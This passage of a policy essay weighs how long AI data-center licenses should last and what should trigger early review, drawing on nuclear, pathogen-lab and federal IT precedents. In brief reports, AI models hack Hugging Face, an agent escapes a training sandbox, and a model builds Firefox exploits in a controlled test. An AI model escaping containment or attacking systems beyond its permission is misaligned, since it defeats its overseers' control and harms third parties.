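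Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and used benchmark scores to adjust them for quality. Over 2025 and 2026, quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points, or roughly half, each year. The posted price of a given model fell by only about 10% a year. Most of the decline came from newer models that offered more for the money, and an operator can often run these on the chips it already has.

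Zhu also found that the price of a completed task stopped falling. Newer reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and the extra tokens canceled out the lower price of each token. A site might therefore produce much more text each year without finishing many more tasks.

These results depend heavily on the benchmarks. When Zhu excluded tests that models may have seen in training, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated yearly price change moved by 0.49 log points, or two-thirds of the original figure. The direction of the software trend is clear, but Zhu's and Epoch's rates are too uncertain to write into a license.

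Even modest software progress would matter over several years. If software let the same chips do 50% more useful work each year, a site that never replaced an accelerator would do 7.6 times as much work after five years, compared with a 5.4-fold gain from hardware improving at Epoch's trend. A site with both would do about 41 times as much. A regulator who checked only the equipment list would see no change at the first site and only the hardware gain at the one with both.

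Sometimes a new model gives a site an ability it didn't have before. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. The same model failed against Chrome, though the researchers thought better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. Because GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, any operator with enough suitable chips could gain this ability by downloading it.

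### Is the facility the wrong thing to license?

Someone could accept all of this and conclude that the government shouldn't license facilities. A data center full of accelerators can forecast the weather, answer customer complaints or train a model to write computer viruses, all with the same peak capacity. If the danger comes from particular models and training runs, a license term based on the building or its chips won't match the risk.

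The Firefox test supports this view. At the September 2026 rental price of $2.75 an hour for an H100, $1,000 would rent a server with eight of them for less than two days. Such a server's capacity is less than a ten-thousandth of the 10^20 threshold. Once developers release a dangerous model for anyone to download, licensing the largest sites won't keep people from using it on small ones.

Developers could also divide a training run among several sites. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site might have its own owner, license and expiry date. A license can cover a group of linked data centers, but the regulator would have to know about the links, and an operator could add links without changing any accelerators. Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they do this, so it is a gap to plan for but not yet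 a common way around a facility rule.

These points are a good argument against relying on a facility license alone. No license term could be short enough to keep up with every new model, and a regulator that wanted to judge models would need to examine them directly.

But some of what the government might want to control does belong to the site, such as the guards, locks, network connections and staff access that determine how easily a thief could copy a model's weights. A license for the model can require good security, but someone still has to inspect the place where the weights are stored. The developer may rent that place from another company, as OpenAI does from Microsoft in Smith's example.

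Capacity is also a property of the site. It limits how quickly the operator can train a large model and how many copies can run at once, though it doesn't reveal what the operator will do. A regulator who knows that a site could repeat Grok 4's training in three weeks will want earlier notice of new projects than one who thinks it would take 200 days.

The operator of a compute facility can also report how it is used, because it knows who rents the accelerators, how many each customer uses and for how long. A developer that hid a training run from the regulator would still need computing power, so a facility license could require the operator to report large jobs and keep records for inspectors to compare with the developer's account. Inspectors could use this information to find out that someone had trained a model, but not whether the model was safe.

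The security a site needs depends on which models it stores, so the facility and its models can't be considered completely separately. Locks and network controls that are adequate for a model anyone can download may be far too weak for an unreleased model that can break into other computers. An operator could switch from storing the first kind to storing the second overnight, on the same chips.

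## How long should a compute facility license last?

A data center building may last 25 years and its accelerators about six, while a finding that the site's network defenses are adequate could be out of date within a year. No single license term suits all three. The best design is probably a lasting license for the site, with a separate, shorter authorization for each large installation of accelerators. Unless the regulator decided whether to authorize new hardware within weeks or a couple of months, this system would need more reviewers than a simple short license would. If Congress wanted one license with one expiry date, about five years would be a defensible compromise.

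Few people have written about license terms for data centers, so the evidence has to come from other licensing systems, and applying it to AI hardware involves some guesswork. One useful way to compare the designs is by what happens if neither the operator nor the regulator acts.

| Design | Closest working example | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Long fixed term | Power reactors | Operation continues for decades, then stops |
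| Short fixed term | Laboratories holding dangerous pathogens | Operation stops within a few years |
| No expiry, with periodic review | British nuclear sites, most American research reactors | Operation continues |
| Lasting site license with hardware authorizations | British nuclear sites, in part | The site keeps its license, but its hardware must eventually stop |

### Long terms and the people who lend the money

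The best argument for a long term is that it helps someone pay for the building. A lender that expects repayment over fifteen years wants to know that the borrower can operate for fifteen years. Suppose the regulator refuses 2% of renewals at random. With a three-year license, the owner would need four renewals before the loan ended, and the chance of getting all four would be:

0.98^4 ≈ 0.92

The lender would face about an 8% chance that the borrower would lose the license before repaying the loan. With a five-year license the chance would be about 4%, and with a twenty-year license no renewal would fall due during the loan.

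The 2% is only an illustration. Real refusals wouldn't be random, since a careful operator would face less risk at each renewal than a careless one, and the NRC's record with reactors suggests that refusals might be very rare. A long term also can't protect a lender from revocation, which can happen in any year.

Losing a license should also hurt a data center's owner less than a reactor's owner. A reactor that can't run has almost no other use. A data center owner could remove enough accelerators to fall below the licensing threshold, or rent the halls to a company that runs ordinary websites. A lender might lose some of the income it expected, but probably not the whole value of the building. Reactor owners therefore have a better claim to a term of several decades.

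Owners can recover the cost of chips faster than the cost of buildings. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in 2023 would earn half of its six-year income in the first two years. A lender who accepts chips as collateral should want most of its money back within a few years, so permission lasting about that long would be enough.

The NRC has recently favored long terms. In July 2025 it extended design certifications, which approve a standard reactor design, from 15 years to 40. Its July 2026 proposal would do the same for manufacturing licenses, which allow a company to build reactors in a factory. The NRC argues that the longer term would not reduce safety, because it could still impose new requirements if a problem appeared. But no company has received a manufacturing license under the current rules, so the NRC has no experience with even a 15-year one.

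That argument also relies heavily on the regulator, which must notice the problem and then win any dispute about whether the operator has to fix it. A regulator that approved a data center in 2022 could not have examined its defenses against the AI models of 2026, some of which can write working attacks on current software. Under a twenty-year license, the operator would not have to defend that approval until 2042.

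### Short terms and the work of reviewing them

Under a short license term, the operator must show every few years that the facility is still acceptable. This is especially useful to a new agency that doesn't yet know which facts about a data center matter most.

*Registration and related security risk assessments*, a federal rule in the eCFR, limits certificates of registration to three years for American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, such as the Ebola virus. Each certificate covers one location, which can be a room, a building or a group of buildings, and lists the pathogens and activities that the government has approved there. The laboratory must name a responsible official, and the Attorney General's security assessment covers that person and, for private laboratories, the owners.

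The main control on new work, though, is prior government approval, not the three-year limit. A laboratory that wants to add a pathogen four months into its registration must apply then and wait for approval. Expiry is a backstop for changes that the laboratory failed to report or didn't recognize as changes, such as a gradual decline in training. A compute license that copied only the three-year term would lack the approval requirement.

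Short terms also create more work for the regulator. The NRC's fastest reactor renewals in 2026 took about a year. For microreactors, which are much smaller and simpler, NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) estimates 6 to 12 months from accepting an application to issuing an operating license, if the application is complete and any objections are resolved quickly. One year is therefore a fairly optimistic estimate for a full review of a large data center. The table uses it for a hypothetical regulator with 60 sites.

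| License term | Share of the term a one-year review takes | Average wait from a change to expiry | Capacity growth during that wait | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | 1.5 years | 1.7× | 20 |
| 5 years | 20% | 2.5 years | 2.3× | 12 |
| 10 years | 10% | 5 years | 5.4× | 6 |
| 20 years | 5% | 10 years | 29× | 3 |

The average wait in the table is half the term, on the assumption that a change is equally likely at any moment. An operator who wanted to avoid attention could install new chips the week after a renewal, when the next scheduled decision would be almost a full term away. The growth column applies Epoch AI's trend of 40% a year to a site that has a fixed power supply and always runs the newest chips.

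With three-year terms, this regulator would have 20 reviews under way at any time. The NRC approved about 11 second renewals a year in the 18 months to June 2026, after more than two decades of practice. A new agency would have to work almost twice as fast, on a kind of facility nobody has reviewed before.

The system could break down if reviews took longer. Before the recent changes, second renewals of reactor licenses took about two and a half years on average. At that speed, each review would take 83% of a three-year term, and 50 of the 60 sites would be under review at once. Reviewers with that much work would be tempted to copy the previous review's conclusions.

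The deadline for renewal applications causes another problem. The five-year deadline for power reactors would fall two years before a three-year license began. Keeping the deadline at one eighth of the term, as in a forty-year license, would leave only four and a half months for a one-year review. A one-year deadline would leave enough time, but the operator would have to apply with only two years of experience.

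### What happened to research reactors

The NRC has already seen how a backlog can make license expiry dates meaningless. It regulates about 30 small reactors that produce no electricity, mostly at universities. Its *Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal* (2024), the rule that ended most of these reactors' license terms, includes a history of what went wrong.

The NRC's predecessor licensed most of these reactors in the late 1950s and 1960s. Renewal was mainly paperwork until 1976, when the NRC decided to review each reactor as thoroughly as it would a new one. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC turned its attention to power plants and suspended research-reactor renewals for several years. It then caught up by issuing many twenty-year renewals in a short period, based mostly on generic evaluations.

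Those renewals began to expire together in the late 1990s, just as the original forty-year licenses were running out. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC put off many of the reviews again. The timely-renewal rule extended the old licenses, so the reactors kept running throughout, and for years the expiry dates did not lead to prompt reviews.

A compute licensing law could easily create the same kind of surge. If all 60 sites received five-year licenses in the first year, all 60 would come up for renewal in the fifth, instead of the 12 a year in the table. The regulator could avoid this by giving the first licenses different lengths, say from three to seven years. When the NRC ended the research reactors' license terms, it similarly spread the due dates for their first updated safety reports over five years.

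The NRC's commissioners asked for a better system in 2008, and the final rule came out in December 2024. That took sixteen years, about four times as long as the median accelerator design stays at the frontier. Congress should therefore be wary of writing an exact license term into law on the assumption that someone will correct it later.

### Should the term equal one refresh cycle?

The obvious answer for AI hardware is to make the license last only as long as the chips it was based on. The regulator would then examine each new generation as it arrived.

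This can work at a site with one batch of chips. The operator opens with new accelerators and a five-year license, then replaces the accelerators as the license ends. But if the replacements arrive six months after the renewal, they will run for four and a half years before the license expires again. The operator would also have to say at least a year in advance which chips it planned to buy, because the review takes that long.

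At a site with several batches, matching the term to the chips achieves very little. An operator that filled one hall a year from 2025 to 2028 and replaced the chips after five years would make four installations under a five-year license starting in January 2027: in 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2031. If each happens in the middle of the year, the waits until expiry are:

4.5 + 3.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 10 years

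The average is 2.5 years, exactly the same as for changes made at random.

It is also unclear which hardware cycle a license term should match. It could be the roughly four years of frontier training or the eight or nine years of total service, and operators change their plans with the market. A term based on today's replacement habits could soon be as arbitrary as one Congress based on how long utilities took to pay off their reactors.

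Ending the license whenever the operator replaces its chips would avoid the guess, but it would reward operators for keeping old hardware. It would also require a full review of the guards, owners and power supply at a site where only the chips had changed.

A term of about five years still has some advantages. Reviews would take up a fifth of the term, a change would wait two and a half years on average for the next renewal, and 60 sites would produce 12 renewals a year, close to what the NRC handles for reactors. These advantages depend on how fast reviewers can work and how soon their conclusions go out of date, rather than on how long a chip lasts. A regulator can measure the first two once it has some experience.

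### Licenses that never expire

The 2024 rule removed the expiry date from most research-reactor licenses. Operators must instead send the NRC an updated safety report at least every five years. The order that put this into effect, listed in Justia's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission February 12, 2025* (2025), amended existing licenses and set the first due dates.

More frequent updates should make safety reports more accurate. Under the old system, operators only had to submit one when they applied for renewal, which could be twenty years or more after the last one. Some reports no longer matched the requirements that applied to the reactor, and because of staff turnover, nobody at the university remembered why. A few of these facilities have only one part-time employee. A data center has far more staff, but its equipment changes much faster, so a twenty-year-old description of it would be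 useless.

The NRC gave three reasons why research reactor licenses could have no expiry date. The first is that the reactors pose little risk, since most sit in enough water to keep the fuel from overheating without emergency cooling. The second is that they have few problems with aging. The third is that their designs change slowly, and the NRC receives only about five license amendment requests a year from all these facilities combined.

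Aging would be a fairly small concern at a data center, because the operator replaces the chips. But the site would not change slowly, since a single refresh can multiply its capacity. Nor would it count as low-risk to the people who want to license frontier data centers, who want licenses because they think the risk is high. The NRC kept expiry dates for testing facilities, which could release more radiation in an accident, and for commercial facilities, whose terms the Atomic Energy Act limits to forty years. Its reasoning therefore gives little support to open-ended licenses for the largest AI sites.

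Britain is a better precedent because it grants full-size nuclear power stations licenses with no expiry date. According to *Relicensing*, a page from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), one license can in principle last from a site's construction to its final clean-up. The operator needs a new license to extend the site's boundary or build an installation that the current one doesn't cover, and a new operator needs its own. ONR can revoke a license at any time.

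The license requires the operator to review the site's safety periodically. ONR's *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022) tells inspectors to expect a full review every ten years and to accept a longer interval only in exceptional cases. The operator judges whether the plant is fit to run for another ten years and looks ahead to the end of its life, including decommissioning. The review must be "wide ranging, 'open minded' and challenging", and it covers management and staffing as well as equipment.

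The British review is much broader than an American renewal review, which doesn't compare the plant with current standards for new ones. According to ONR's *LC 15*, an inspection guide of December 2025, the British operator makes that comparison, ranks the shortfalls by their importance to safety, and carries out whatever improvements are reasonably practicable. If an improvement isn't practicable, the operator has to justify leaving it out.

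These reviews can lead to new operating limits. NEI Magazine describes one that did, after the graphite core of British reactors cracked. Such cracking is expected with age, but ONR's acceptance depended on a revised program of inspection and monitoring.

The strongest argument for this design is that it allows an honest review without the threat of closure. A regulator that finds a moderate problem at renewal must either refuse the license, which could idle billions of dollars of equipment, or grant it with conditions that the operator will resist. With a periodic review, the regulator can ask for improvements on a timetable. The operator may also be more candid about weaknesses if admitting them doesn't risk closing the site.

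On the other hand, a British reactor has no expiry date, so its operator has less reason to finish a review quickly. ONR can direct an operator to carry out a review within a set period, though it says it rarely uses that power. It can also intervene between the ten-year reviews. Operators carry out shorter reviews in those years, some of them during planned maintenance shutdowns, and may need ONR's consent to restart the reactor.

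Data centers have no such shutdowns. The closest equivalent is a refresh, when the operator has switched off the old chips in a hall but not yet switched on the new ones. A periodic-review system that made no use of this gap would lose much of what makes the British system work. Ten years between full reviews would also be too long for a site that might replace all its chips twice in that time.

### Authorizing computer systems continuously

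Before a federal agency runs a computer system, a senior official must accept its security risks in writing. This decision, called an authorization to operate, is in a sense a license. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets the policy in Circular A-130, used to require a new authorization at least every three years. In 2016 it revised the circular and told agencies to move toward ongoing authorization, in which the official keeps reviewing the decision as new security data comes in.

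The fixed interval suited computers badly because staff prepared a thick set of documents every three years, which began to go out of date with the next software update. Under ongoing authorization, the official can review the system again at any time, either on a schedule or in response to an event.

Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology sets two conditions for ongoing authorization. The system must first pass a full initial authorization, and the agency must have a working program that monitors all of its security controls. Without that monitoring, an authorization could continue with nobody checking the controls.

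A data center could supply much of the necessary data automatically, including counts of active chips, records of who has logged in and lists of missing software updates. The regulator could then notice a change within days instead of years. But automatic monitoring detects only what it is set up to measure. It wouldn't reveal that a foreign investor had gained influence over the operator, or that the guards had become careless.

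The incentives also differ. The federal official accepts a risk on behalf of the agency that will suffer if the system fails, whereas a private operator reporting to a regulator may save money by making its security look better than it is. Inspectors would therefore have to check the operator's data on site. Continuous monitoring is a good supplement to any of the four designs but a weak substitute for a license decision.

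### A lasting site license with shorter hardware authorizations

An early site permit settles most questions about whether a site is suitable for a reactor before anyone applies to build there. It currently lasts up to twenty years, and the holder must renew it to keep its benefits. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing the permit's expiry date and putting a time limit on some of the findings behind it.

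Findings about earthquakes, weather, flooding, geology, nearby industry and population would have "finality" for twenty years, as would the environmental review. This means that when someone later applies to build, the NRC would treat those questions as settled, and opponents generally couldn't reopen them. After twenty years, the applicant would have to evaluate them again. The holder could update the findings at any time and get another twenty years of finality. Limits on the design of the future plant would not expire.

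The NRC objects that the renewal date under the current rule has no connection to changes at the site or to the holder's plans. It has issued six of these permits. Two are almost twenty years old, and no one has used them in an application to build. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* notes that financing for a nuclear project, or the market for its power, may take longer than twenty years to mature.

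The same split would let a data center keep its license while each finding expired on its own schedule. A finding about flood risk might reasonably last twenty years, but one about the network's resistance to attackers might last only a year or two. A finding about peak capacity would hold until the operator installed different chips. The regulator could then review only the findings that were out of date.

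But an early site permit doesn't allow anyone to run a reactor. Thirty-year-old earthquake data in the permit endanger nobody, because someone must update them before building. A data center with an outdated security finding would still be running, with valuable model weights behind defenses that nobody had recently approved. The split is safe for an operating facility only if some operations have to stop when an important finding lapses.

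Authorizations for the hardware could do that job. The regulator would review the site's owner, physical security, power supply and network before it opened, and again every ten years. Each large batch of accelerators would need its own authorization, which might last six years, so that most of the chips would be removed before it expired. The operator would have to update any outdated findings before switching on new hardware or extending the authorization for old hardware. Findings about network security would need their own deadline, because they would become outdated between batches.

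A lasting license can be combined with narrower permissions, as Britain does for nuclear sites. BEC Business Cluster's *ONR grants nuclear site licence for Sizewell C* reproduces a statement by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) on a new power station in Suffolk. The company has its site license but still needs ONR's permission to begin nuclear construction, and again at later stages up to commercial operation and beyond.

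This design also gives each lender roughly what it needs. A bank that finances the building gets a site license with no routine expiry date, and a bank that finances the chips gets an authorization that should outlast the loan. If the regulator refuses permission for one hall, the others can keep earning revenue. But a building full of unauthorized chips earns nothing, so the building's lender would value the site license less than a twenty-year license that allowed any hardware.

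Whether the regulator could cope depends on how fast it handled hardware. Suppose each of the 60 sites installs one batch a year, a hardware review takes two months, and a site review takes a year:

site reviews under way: 60 ÷ 10 × 1 year = 6

hardware reviews under way: 60 × 2/12 year = 10

That makes 16 reviews under way at any time, slightly less work for the regulator than the 20 under three-year licenses. The regulator would also see every batch before the chips were switched on, instead of a year and a half later on average. But if hardware reviews took six months, 36 reviews would be under way. The split design needs fewer reviewers than three-year licenses only if hardware decisions take less than about three months, and fewer than five-year licenses only if they take less than about five weeks. This assumes that a month of hardware review needs as many staff as a month of site review,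 which may overstate the staff that hardware reviews need.

Slow decisions would be costly for operators too. A hall of 20,000 H100s, rented out 70% of the time at $2.75 an hour, brings in about $920,000 a day, so a two-month wait would cost about $55 million in rent. An operator could avoid most of this loss by applying when it ordered the chips, if the regulator were willing to decide based on an order.

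The two parts of the license would also be hard to keep separate. New chips could let a site train a model that thieves would try much harder to steal, so the site's existing security might no longer be good enough. The regulator would need the power to require better security when it considers the hardware application, without waiting for the ten-year review. If the regulator judged each batch of chips separately, an operator could also reach an enormous total through a series of modest additions. Every application would therefore have to state the capacity of the whole site, including any linked data centers.

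A new regulator shouldn't issue permanent site licenses when it is just starting out and knows least about what it might have missed. The NRC removed the expiry date from a research reactor's license only after the reactor had passed a full review under modern guidance. Similarly, the first compute site licenses could expire after about ten years, and the regulator could remove the expiry date once a site had passed a second full review.

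## What should trigger a new review before the term ends?

The closest reactor counterpart to a hardware refresh is a power uprate, a license amendment that raises the maximum heat the core may produce. In February 2017 the owner of Peach Bottom asked to raise the limit for each of its two reactors from 3,951 to 4,016 megawatts of heat. The increase was less than 2%, but the NRC had to amend both licenses. If other changes to a plant pass the test in 10 CFR 50.59, owners can make them without NRC approval, but they can't use that test to change the license itself.

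NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* describes three categories:

| Uprate | Usual size | What the owner changes | What the review mainly has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Under 2% | Instruments that measure the flow of feedwater | Whether the new measurement is accurate enough |
| Stretch | Up to 7% | Instrument settings | Whether the plant's original design can handle the extra power |
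| Extended | Up to 20% | Turbines, pumps, generators or transformers | Whether the modified plant is still safe in normal operation and accidents |

The smallest power uprates hardly change the plant. Engineers calculate a reactor's power partly from the flow of feedwater, and their accident analyses allow for some error in the result. A more precise flow meter reduces the error, so the owner can run the reactor at slightly higher power without exceeding the power the analyses assumed.

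An older article in Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRC generally took six to eight months to decide on the smallest uprates and 12 to 16 months to decide on the larger ones.

A compute license could state a maximum peak capacity in the same way. The operator could replace failed chips without applying, but would have to apply before installing enough additional chips to exceed it. The regulator could also approve a planned expansion in advance if it had already checked the power supply and security for the larger site.

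A compute license needs to allow some growth without an amendment, because the NRC's practice of requiring one for every increase would not work for computing. A site growing at Epoch AI's trend of 40% a year would gain 20%, the size of the largest uprates, in six and a half months, and about 25% during a single eight-month review. Engineers can also calculate how extra heat affects a reactor accident, but nobody can calculate how much more dangerous a data center becomes with 20% more computing power.

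### Counting growth from the last review

A simple rule would require a new review before a site's peak capacity exceeds 1.5 times the capacity the regulator last reviewed. The published proposals for licensing AI hardware contain no such figure. The closest provision is the Center for AI Policy's requirement to reapply before "substantially" changing the hardware.

The rule needs a measure of capacity that works across chip generations. If the 100-megawatt site described earlier replaced all its H100s with Blackwell Ultra chips, its 16-bit and 8-bit capacity would each rise by 29%. A 50% rule based on either measure would not require a review, even though the site could now also do 4-bit arithmetic at almost four times its old 8-bit speed.

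One solution is to multiply each speed by the number of bits and use the highest result. American export rules already measure chips in roughly this way. In units of 10^20, the site's score would be:

H100: 1.4 × 8 bits = 11.2

Blackwell Ultra: 5.4 × 4 bits = 21.6

That is an increase of 93%, which would require a review.

The regulator also has to count increases cumulatively. Suppose the site has four equal halls and the operator refits them one at a time. Setting the original capacity at 100 gives:

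| Halls refitted | Site capacity | Increase over the previous step | Increase since the last review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 123 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 146 | 19% | 46% |
| 3 | 170 | 16% | 70% |
| 4 | 193 | 14% | 93% |

If the regulator compared each installation only with the one before, the site could nearly double its capacity without a review. Under the cumulative rule, the operator would need approval before switching on the third hall. The new baseline would then be 170, and the next review would come at about 255. An operator who didn't want to stop halfway could request approval for all four halls at the start.

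Reactor uprates also come in small steps. A list in Nuclear Engineering International shows that Kewaunee received a 1.4% uprate in July 2003 and a 6% uprate in February 2004, or about 7.5% together. Because every uprate needs an amendment, the NRC reviewed both. A compute regulator that allowed some growth without review would have to keep a running total of the increases.

The 50% figure is a judgment, and it depends partly on how many reviews the regulator can handle. This table assumes 60 sites that follow the 40% trend smoothly:

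| Growth that requires a review | Time to reach it | Reviews per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.5 months | 111 |
| 50% | 14.5 months | 50 |
| 100% | 2.1 years | 29 |
| 300% | 4.1 years | 15 |

At 50%, about eight reviews would be under way at any time if each took two months. Real sites grow in jumps, so there would probably be fewer reviews than the table suggests, each covering a larger change. A site that replaced everything once in five years would need one review, for a 5.4-fold increase.

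### Fixed, indexed and relative thresholds

The growth rule applies only to sites that already have a license, so the law also needs a threshold to determine which sites need one. As chips improve, a fixed threshold soon covers fairly ordinary sites. In 8-bit arithmetic, reaching 10^20 FLOP/s takes 50,000 H100s, which need about 70 megawatts with overhead. About 5,700 Rubin chips can do the same on 14 megawatts. In 16-bit arithmetic, 25 Rubin chips would reach ControlAI's threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s, and in 8-bit, six would.

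An indexed threshold rises on a schedule, perhaps by 40% a year. A relative threshold depends on how much computing power others have, and could be a fixed share of the world's AI computing power. The table shows how much electrical power a site at each threshold would need if chips improved by 40% a year and the world's total computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year.

| Threshold | Site's power at the start | Site's power five years later |
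|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^20 FLOP/s | 70 MW | 13 MW |
| Indexed at 40% a year | 70 MW | 70 MW |
| Fixed share of the world total | 70 MW | About 1,500 MW |

The world total is unlikely to keep growing that fast, but the last row shows the problem with a relative threshold. A site could stop needing a license because other companies had built more, even though its own capacity had increased. Operators would also have trouble predicting whether they needed a license, since that would depend on their competitors' purchases.

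Indexing the threshold keeps the number of licensed sites manageable only if the schedule is right. If the threshold rose by 40% a year, a site would need about 134 megawatts to reach it after five years if chips improved by 23% a year, but only about 51 megawatts if they improved by 49%.

Even with a perfect forecast, indexing would gradually let unlicensed sites do work that once required a license. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. At 40% of its peak speed, a site with 10^20 FLOP/s could do 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. After five years of indexing, a site just under the threshold could do it in less than six days.

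Each figure covers the training of one model, not the many experiments before it, so a developer still benefits from much more computing power. But the figures are a strong reason not to raise the threshold automatically. Congress could start with a fixed number and have the regulator reconsider it every year, as the Center for AI Policy's bill proposed for its own thresholds. Before raising it, the regulator would have to explain why sites just below the new threshold no longer needed oversight. The growth rule doesn't have this problem, because its baseline rises only after the regulator reviews the site.

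### Changes that don't show up in the capacity figure

A site can change in important ways while its peak capacity stays the same. Five possible triggers would cover such changes, with different gaps:

| Trigger | What it would catch | What it would miss | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accelerator generation | Faster memory and links between chips | A site that doubles in size with the same chips | Chip models and serial numbers |
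| Link to another site | Training divided among several sites | Undeclared cooperation over ordinary connections | Network records and job schedules |
| Switch to training | New models at a site approved only for running them | Dangerous uses of finished models | Job logs and customers' declarations |
| New owner or main customer | A change in who controls or uses the site | Informal pressure from lenders or investors | Ownership filings and rental contracts |
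| Security incident | A safeguard that has failed | A theft nobody noticed | Incident reports and access logs |

"Generation" is partly a marketing term, and a company that designs its own chips could avoid using it. A new chip model should probably require notice to the regulator rather than automatically trigger a review. The notice would include memory and network speeds, which matter for running agents, and the regulator could ask for a review if the gain was large.

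A trigger for links between sites shouldn't depend only on connection speed. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A 100-gigabit connection, the speed in the 2023 executive order, could carry that in under three minutes. A 1-gigabit connection would take about four and a half hours, which might be fast enough if the sites exchanged results only once or twice a day. A better test is whether the sites work on the same job, in which case the regulator should add their capacities. Linking two equal sites would double the capacity available to each job, so the 50% rule would require a review of both licenses.

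Running a model is harder to distinguish from training one than it used to be. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to favor the better attempts. Generating the attempts looks much like ordinary use, so a site could do much of the computation for training a model whose weights are updated elsewhere. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws mostly assumed that progress came from larger pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. That warning was sound, although Caputo's suggestion that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" looks wrong after the gains of 2026. A license would need to cover any large job that contributes to training, wherever the developer updates the weights.

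The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC's written consent before anyone transfers a reactor license, including through a sale of the company that controls it. A compute license could require the same consent for a change of owner. Customers change far more often, so reviewing each new one would be excessive. But a data center used for weather forecasting may need much better security once a frontier developer rents most of it. The license could therefore require the operator to notify the regulator when a customer takes, say, half the site's capacity, so that the regulator can check whether the security is still adequate.

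Incidents are the clearest evidence that a safeguard isn't working. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for training. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

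If every report led to a full review, some operators would try to avoid one by classifying incidents as minor or not looking for them. The law could require operators to report a wide range of incidents promptly, with heavy penalties for concealment, but require a review only for the serious ones. Reviewers could then concentrate on the safeguard that failed, much as the NRC sends a special team to a reactor.

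### When outside knowledge makes a safeguard obsolete

In December 2026, a discovery changed what operators could assume about their security, even though their hardware had not changed. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical and "have always existed", according to the statement, so the systems that rely on this cryptography had always been weaker than their owners thought.

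The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics. They still moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, and planned to switch critical systems earlier. They also tightened security around their most capable models.

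Suppose a regulator had approved a data center's security in November 2026, and the operator used encryption for staff logins, connections between buildings and backup copies of model weights. A month later the chips, guards and software would be the same, but the approval might rest on a wrong assumption about the encryption. Neither a capacity rule nor an incident rule would require a review, and the next scheduled one might be years away. Waiting could do harm even if nobody can exploit the weakness yet, because a thief can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later.

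The operator couldn't be responsible for noticing this kind of problem, because the statement doesn't name the affected algorithms. The regulator would need access to confidential findings and the power to act on them. Even then, it might receive mixed advice. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two government notices from December 2. The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three agencies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

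If many sites share a weakness, the regulator could send one order to every licensee, as the NRC did after Fukushima. This would be faster than sixty separate license reviews. Operators might have a month to list where they use the affected cryptography and several more to replace it, starting with whatever protects unreleased weights. Sites could keep running in the meantime unless the regulator found an urgent danger.

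New knowledge is the hardest trigger to put into a formula, and it gives the regulator the most discretion. Operators might reasonably fear an order every time someone publishes a worrying paper. Congress could require the regulator to identify the approved safeguard that the new finding undermines and explain why it can't wait for the next scheduled review.

### Limits based on what models can do

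On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of trigger, based on AI capability rather than directly on the date or the amount of hardware. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

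They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure earlier in November and published the company's figures.

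Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh about the principle, since a reactor's power limit can also rise after a review. But the proposal can't bind any lab until it has a first limit and an enforcer.

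Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measurements but gives three reasons not to base a limit on loss. Developers measure loss after pretraining, so it doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. They can make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk that models pursue the wrong goals.

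Evidence for the first objection comes from OpenAI's models. Kaplan compared their losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The last two columns below apply hypothetical limits of 0.88 for the loss and 140 for the score.

| Model | Loss | Capability score | Crosses the loss limit? | Crosses the score limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
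| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
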